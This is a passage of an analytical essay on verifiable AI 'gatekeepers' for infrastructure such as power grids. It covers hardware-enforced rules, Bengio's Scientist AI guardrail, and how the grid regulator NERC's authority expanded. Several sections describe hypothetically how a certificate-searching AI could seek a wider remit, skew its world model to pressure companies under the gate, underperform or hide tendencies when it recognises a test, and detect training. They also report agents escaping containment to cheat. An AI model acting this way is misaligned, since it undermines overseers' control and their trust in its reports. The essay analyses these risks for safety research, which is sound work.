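The same device can enforce rules, which would help in a prisoner's dilemma. Petrie and colleagues suggest that it could require an unexpired licence for large computations, or stop a training run if the model did too well on a test of dangerous abilities. It could also encrypt a model so that only approved chips could run it, and only with particular safeguards. If one of those safeguards was a gatekeeper, no one could run a stolen copy of the model without it.

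But a chip can't check the whole safeguard. It could confirm that the grid's gatekeeper was running, but not that the electricity company had removed every other way for the AI to reach the switches. It also couldn't check whether the specification was any good.

The technology isn't ready either. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) identifies the secure processor and the tamper-proof enclosure as the main difficulties. It estimates that chips with simpler seals, which reveal tampering but don't prevent it, could be available in one to five years, but these would need separate enforcement. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers both retrofitting existing chips and redesigning new ones. If retrofitting works, it could save years, because governments wouldn't have to wait for companies to replace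 their existing chips.

### Four objections

**Compulsory proofs would be expensive.** They would also be hardest to produce where people understand the world least, so a general requirement could stop useful work that nobody can yet model. A government might respond by accepting weaker proofs, but *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) warns that weak rules can backfire. It models regulation as a minimum level of investment in safety, with a penalty for anyone who falls below it. With gates, a company might prove something trivial, advertise its AI as "certified", and persuade customers to drop other precautions. A firm can also believe it complies while its gate is in the wrong place, as the compulsory checks on stock market orders show.

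**Established companies would gain an advantage.** If modelling and auditing cost £2 million per certified product, a company with annual sales of £1 billion would spend 0.2% of its revenue to certify one, while a start-up with sales of £4 million would spend half. Large companies might therefore support the rule and lobby for stricter versions of it. Open tools, shared models and exemptions for small users would reduce the cost. Petrie and colleagues consider a minimal rule for small-scale uses that would limit only how many chips an owner could connect.

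Exemptions, though, make **evasion** easier. A developer could train a model on chips made before the rule, on smuggled chips, or on many small groups of chips that each qualify for an exemption. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) cites a report that smuggling Nvidia's AI chips into China had become an industry. Better algorithms would also help evaders. If better algorithms cut the necessary computing power to a third every year, a model that needs 9,000 chips today would need 1,000 in two years. Regulators would then have to keep lowering the threshold, which would bring many more users under the rule.

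Inspectors would also struggle to find a secret project. Dalrymple pointed out in July that countries can hide data centres under mountains, and that AI development doesn't shake the ground or leave traces in the air as nuclear tests do. Hardware rules could still slow a secret project by making unrestricted chips scarce. That might be enough in a close race, but it couldn't guarantee that nobody had cheated.

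**Whoever controls the rules would have enormous power.** Petrie and colleagues say this could be anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. They want the design to be open source so that all parties can check it for hidden controls. Openness would help people discover abuse, but it wouldn't stop a quorum from openly adopting a rule that served its own members.

Much would depend on the voting rules and on whether training runs are allowed by default. Suppose five states control the rules and any decision needs four votes, so any two states can block one. If every large training run needs approval, two states can stop everyone else's research. If runs can go ahead unless the states forbid them, two states can stop a new restriction, even in an emergency.

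Petrie and colleagues suggest designing chips to stop working unless they receive new software every few months, so that owners can't avoid security fixes or new rules. If those updates needed the same four votes, a dispute among the five states could shut down AI around the world within months, including AI that hospitals and electricity grids had come to depend on.

The same updates could extend the rules without anyone replacing a chip. A quorum might start by requiring proofs only for the largest training runs, then apply the requirement to any AI that handles money or gives advice. Petrie and colleagues consider permanently allowing certain kinds of work, which no later vote could forbid. That would protect ordinary users, but it would also prevent the states from acting if one of those uses turned out to be dangerous.

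## Whether growth comes from the verifier or from institutions

**Intrinsic growth** in a gatekeeper's authority would come from its own AI. Training might give that AI goals nobody intended, or reward it for finding proofs, which is easier when more of the world is under control. **Institutional growth** would come from regulators, insurers, courts, operators and vendors finding more uses for the gatekeeper. An insurer might charge less if a company required the gatekeeper's approval for maintenance work, for example, or a court might treat a missing certificate as negligence.

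Growth that comes from the verifier also needs different remedies from growth that comes from institutions, since retraining an AI wouldn't change an insurer's terms and a law restraining regulators wouldn't change what an AI had learned. Technical dependence, competition and deference to proofs mostly spread the verifier's authority through institutions, because people still make the decision.

### Which parts could seek control

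The case for intrinsic growth starts from the argument that power is useful for almost any goal. An AI that is trying to cure a disease or keep a grid stable will usually do better if it keeps running, has more resources and faces less interference. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites theoretical work suggesting that nearly all goal-directed systems would adopt these as subgoals if they were capable enough. To act on them, an AI needs a goal that extends into the future, enough knowledge to see how control would help, and some way to gain that control.

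A proof checker has none of these, and it works the same way no matter how many industries use it. But the AI models that draft the world model, help write the specification and search for certificates may be capable agents, so the argument could apply to them.

How developers reward these models strongly affects whether the models gain from widening their own scope. Suppose an AI earns one point for each daily schedule it certifies, and succeeds on 70% of days because a nearby data centre's demand is hard to predict. It could instead spend a day preparing a case for putting the data centre under the gate, earn nothing that day, and then succeed on 90% of days. If training scores each day separately, the AI loses 0.7 points on average by preparing the case. If training adds up the points over 30 days, the AI can expect 26.1 points with the wider scope and 21 without it. The longer reward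 therefore favours scope growth that nobody asked for.

Daily scoring has a milder problem. The AI may favour schedules that restrict unpredictable customers, because those schedules are easier to certify. The gate's authority would stay the same, but customers would have less freedom.

An AI that only submits models and proofs can't extend its own remit unless it breaks out of its software or persuades someone, because people control access to the equipment. It could persuade people by drafting a world model that assumes the worst about every company outside the gate, so that proofs keep failing until those companies join. Auditors looking for missing dangers might not object to too much caution. Intrinsic growth could therefore look like an ordinary engineering recommendation.

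Nobody has observed the AI parts of a gatekeeper seeking a wider remit, since none of ARIA's gatekeepers is in live use. There is better evidence that AI agents can pursue unwanted goals. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes incidents from 2026 in which agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and coordinated towards goals nobody had specified. Those agents had far more ways to act than a program that can only submit proofs, so the incidents are a reason to restrict a gatekeeper's AI parts but don't show that those parts would seek a wider remit.

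### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio's proposed solution is Scientist AI, a highly intelligent AI with very little ability to act and no goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that an AI is dangerous in the ways they fear only if it combines intelligence, the ability to act and the pursuit of goals. One part of Scientist AI would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. The system would keep no memory from one question to the next.

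The researchers want to use Scientist AI as a guardrail for other AI systems. When another AI proposes an action, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action violates at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule, and the guardrail would block the action if that probability exceeded a threshold. For example, a guardrail with a 0.5% threshold would block the grid AI's text to two million households if the predictor estimated a 3% chance that the text would cause an overload.

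Scientist AI can therefore give an estimate where a gatekeeper has no model to check against, but the estimate comes without a proof. People would have to trust the predictor, and the case for trusting it depends on how developers train it.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues warn that even an AI that only answers questions could be dangerous if it tried to maximise its long-term accuracy, because it could make the world more predictable to achieve this. The certificate-searching AI with a 30-day reward has a similar incentive. Scientist AI would learn from a fixed set of data, and its training would never reward it for what happened after it gave an answer.

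LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, released a formal safety case for this design in July 2026. It calls the training rule consequence invariance. The training data would also distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the predictor learned to explain human goals and biases without adopting them. The main theorem can be written as:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

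Bengio and colleagues group possible predictors by how well they score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated false estimates, and that C is small because training never selects predictors for the consequences of their estimates. But nobody has measured either number for a working system.

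The 2026 design also has a different threshold from the 2025 one, comparing the odds of harm if the system gives an answer with the odds if it withholds one. If the guardrail blocked anything that more than doubled the odds, it would block an action that raised the risk from 0.1% to 0.3%, but allow one that raised it from 10% to 15%, which adds 25 times as much risk. A grid operator would probably want an absolute limit as well, especially for nights when the grid is already under strain.

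LawZero's *Research* page also describes experiments on language models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one of several sentences, then asked the model which one. The models could often answer with perfect accuracy. One of the disturbances resembles a technique that developers use in training, so the researchers raise the possibility that a model could tell when it is in training. If so, good behaviour in training would be weaker evidence that an AI has no unwanted goals.

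### Objections to Scientist AI

In an online discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one critic said the paper drew too sharp a line between agents and other systems. An AI that rates chess moves is only a classifier, but it becomes a chess player if someone always plays the move it rates highest. A guardrail is similar, because its estimates directly determine which actions go ahead.

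A defender replied that the danger depends mainly on training. An AI trained over several years to raise a company's share price would almost certainly be a powerful agent, while one scored only on its answers is much less likely to become one. This seems right, but it makes agency a matter of degree. Another participant pointed out that the safer method might need more computing power to reach the same ability, and that the extra computing could make the AI more agentic again.

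Bengio and colleagues say that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it guards. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) questions why people who had a trustworthy AI that capable would use the untrusted one at all. A gatekeeper largely avoids this problem because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. LawZero may eventually answer the objection by replacing the untrusted AI. In an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Bengio said that the next step after the guardrail would be an agent built from the predictor, which would choose actions by estimating how likely each was to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. The July safety case doesn't cover agents of this kind, or people who deliberately misuse the predictor.

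Critics also worry that Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter. LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists by the time of the interview. In September, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million, according to LawZero (2026), but training a full-scale model would cost billions.

If Scientist AI worked, it would reduce the risk of intrinsic growth but make institutional growth easier. One of the main obstacles to extending a gatekeeper into fields such as hiring or education is that they lack formal models. A predictor that could estimate the harm from any action described in ordinary language would remove that obstacle. People would also choose which harms to block, so a government could widen the guardrail's reach by rewriting a sentence. Bengio told Wiblin that a small group using AI to concentrate power was probably more likely than loss of control, partly because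 he could now see a technical way to avoid loss of control.

### Function creep

Legal scholars call one kind of institutional growth "function creep". *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system properly does. Each step looks like a small extension of the one before, but together the steps give the system a different purpose that people never had a chance to debate.

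Suppose a grid company records every schedule its gatekeeper rejects so that engineers can find weaknesses in the model. An insurer asks for these records and uses them to set premiums. A bank then asks what the premiums are before it makes a loan. Companies start avoiding any plan the gatekeeper might reject, including plans they would have carried out without AI. The software and the specification haven't changed, but the gatekeeper now influences decisions that nobody is required to submit to it.

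A reply to accounts like Koops's, published by the AI Now Institute, argues that function creep is the normal way algorithmic systems operate. These systems are easy to repurpose, and organisations have political reasons to do so. A gatekeeper built from reusable parts would be especially easy to extend. Existing rules can also change what people consider reasonable. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* discusses an "is-ought heuristic", in which people take the existence of a rule as a sign that it is right.

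### How North America's grid rules grew

Reliability rules for North America's grid show how institutions can extend a safeguard over decades. The industry founded NERC in 1968, after a major blackout in the northeast, and companies followed its rules voluntarily. On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees while a software fault kept operators from seeing alarms. The failures spread, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. Investigators from both countries found that companies had broken NERC's rules and recommended making those rules compulsory.

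The US Congress did so in 2005 by adding section 215 to the Federal Power Act. FERC, the federal energy regulator, put NERC in charge of writing and enforcing the standards. In 2007, FERC approved the first 83 standards, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

Congress had explicitly included cybersecurity in the law, and FERC approved eight cybersecurity standards in 2008. At first, companies decided which of their own assets were critical enough to need protection. A version approved in 2013 replaced the companies' own judgment with common criteria and applied at least some requirements to less critical systems too. That year, gunmen damaged a substation in California, and FERC then ordered NERC to write a standard for physical security.

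**Smaller generators** had to register later. Most power stations had to register with NERC only if their capacity was above about 75 megawatts and they connected at 100 kilovolts or more, so many solar and wind farms were exempt. But grid faults sometimes caused many solar plants to cut their output at once, as during a California wildfire in 2016. In 2022, FERC ordered NERC to register more solar and wind farms. The threshold for them fell to about 20 megawatts and 60 kilovolts, with a registration deadline of May 2026.

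In July 2024, a transmission line fault in Virginia caused data centres to disconnect about 1,500 megawatts of demand almost simultaneously, leaving the grid with too much power. In February 2026, NERC announced that it would extend its programmes to large electricity users, citing disturbances involving Virginia data centres and Texas cryptocurrency facilities, and the rapid growth of data centres (NERC, 2026).

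NERC again started with voluntary guidelines, which Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* describes as temporary while NERC updated its standards. In April, it published draft criteria that would require many data centres and cryptocurrency mines to register, according to Steptoe's *NERC Releases Proposed Registration Requirements for Computational Load Customers*. NERC issued an alert in May, but only organisations that had already registered had to respond, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026).

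On 16 July, FERC (2026) told NERC to submit final registration criteria by 31 December 2026 and a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027. NERC must also file its first standards for these users by the end of December, according to *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (Wilson, Li and Grostefon, 2026). The order put no immediate requirements on data centres, and the criteria won't apply in the United States until FERC approves them.

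Congress didn't have to pass another law for this, because NERC's authority already covered every "user, owner or operator" of the high-voltage grid, and a large data centre is a user. That broad wording let regulators respond to a new danger, but it also let them extend the rules to an industry that had barely affected the grid in 2005. A law that required a gatekeeper to approve "any action affecting the grid" would let regulators extend the rules even further.

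This growth doesn't fit Koops's definition very well, because hardly any of it was imperceptible. Most extensions followed a known failure or attack, and regulators announced them publicly and invited comments. The organisation whose authority would grow also supported the expansion. When the US energy secretary proposed reforms in October 2025 for connecting large electricity users, NERC filed comments arguing that FERC needed to act, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Directs NERC to Submit Rules Addressing Risks* (2026).

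NERC's authority still has important limits. Section 215 excludes local distribution networks and gives NERC no power to order new power stations or transmission lines. NERC also can't regulate gas wells, even though frozen wells contributed to the Texas blackout. After another winter storm in 2022, staff at FERC and NERC asked legislators to create reliability rules for gas. Engineers had a strong technical reason to extend NERC's authority to gas, but the law prevented NERC from doing so by itself.

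NERC also does not approve each action a company takes. Most of its standards are ongoing requirements, such as how a generator must respond to a fault, although regional coordinators can give binding instructions when the grid is in danger. The number of companies under the rules has therefore grown much faster than anyone's power to veto their everyday decisions. A gatekeeper would start with such a veto, so a similar expansion would be more intrusive.

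### Remedies for each kind of growth

Limits on training and design are the best protection against intrinsic growth. Developers can score each certificate separately, so that the AI gains nothing from making future proofs easier. They can also keep the AI from editing the list of actions that need approval. If engineers want a wider world model, an AI that doesn't search for certificates should assess whether it is needed. *AI Safety* (2026) similarly recommends supplementing Scientist AI's estimates with partly independent controls.

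Institutional growth needs legal limits. A statute could list the commands a gate may block, as ARYA's kernel does in software, and require new legislation to add another. The limits in section 215 suggest this can work, but a legislature may take years to close a dangerous gap.

Expiry dates can help when people accept a safeguard in an emergency and then get used to it. VORTEX's *The Cliquet Effect and Antiterrorism Legislation* (2025) describes how measures introduced in a crisis can become very hard to reverse. Expiry dates have a mixed record. The US Patriot Act of 2001 set one for 16 surveillance powers, and Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The other two lapsed in 2020, when Congress failed to agree on a renewal. An expiry date for a gate would work better if the operator also had to keep a tested way of running the grid without the gate. Otherwise, legislators might have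 to renew the gate to avoid a blackout.

Companies under a gatekeeper would also need a way to argue that it shouldn't cover them at all, similar to the exception process in NERC's registration system, according to NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026). That process could take months, but an appeal against a single refusal might have to be decided in minutes. A release override is meant for these faster appeals.

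Separate ownership would keep one organisation from writing the specification, running the gate and also deciding who must use it. The American system is partly separate, since NERC writes the standards and FERC can reject them or order new ones. That didn't stop the expansion to data centres, because both organisations favoured it. Separation is a stronger check if unnecessary refusals harm at least one of the organisations, as they do grid operators and their customers.

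### How to tell the two apart

Either kind of growth could reach the public as a recommendation that people approve, so we could learn little about the cause from their approval. Suppose engineers ask for authority over the data centre because their AI can certify only 70% of schedules without it. They could give the same schedules to an independently built search program that was never rewarded for certificates. If it also certifies about 70%, the difficulty probably lies in the grid. If it certifies 88%, the first AI may be searching poorly or holding back, and the engineers should find out which before they extend the gate's authority to the data centre.

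Developers could test the reward's effect directly by training two sets of AI models that differ only in whether their scores cover one day or 30. If the 30-day set recommends a wider remit much more often, the reward is probably responsible. A negative result would be less informative, because an AI that recognised the test could hide this tendency.

The world model may also contain clues about where the growth comes from. If an AI exaggerates the worst-case demand of companies outside the gate, and its estimates fall as soon as those companies join, the engineers should ask what new information justified the change. The change may be innocent, since a company that joins might share better data or accept a binding limit on its demand.

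Growth driven by institutions would usually leave a record in accident reports, insurance terms, court rulings and regulators' orders. It should also look much the same across companies that use different AI systems, or no AI at all, as it has under NERC. But regulators may rely on an AI's analysis when they write those orders, so operators could record who or what first proposed each extension of authority, then repeat the analysis without that AI's models. If the case for the extension no longer holds, the pressure for it may have come from the AI, even though a regulator signed the order.
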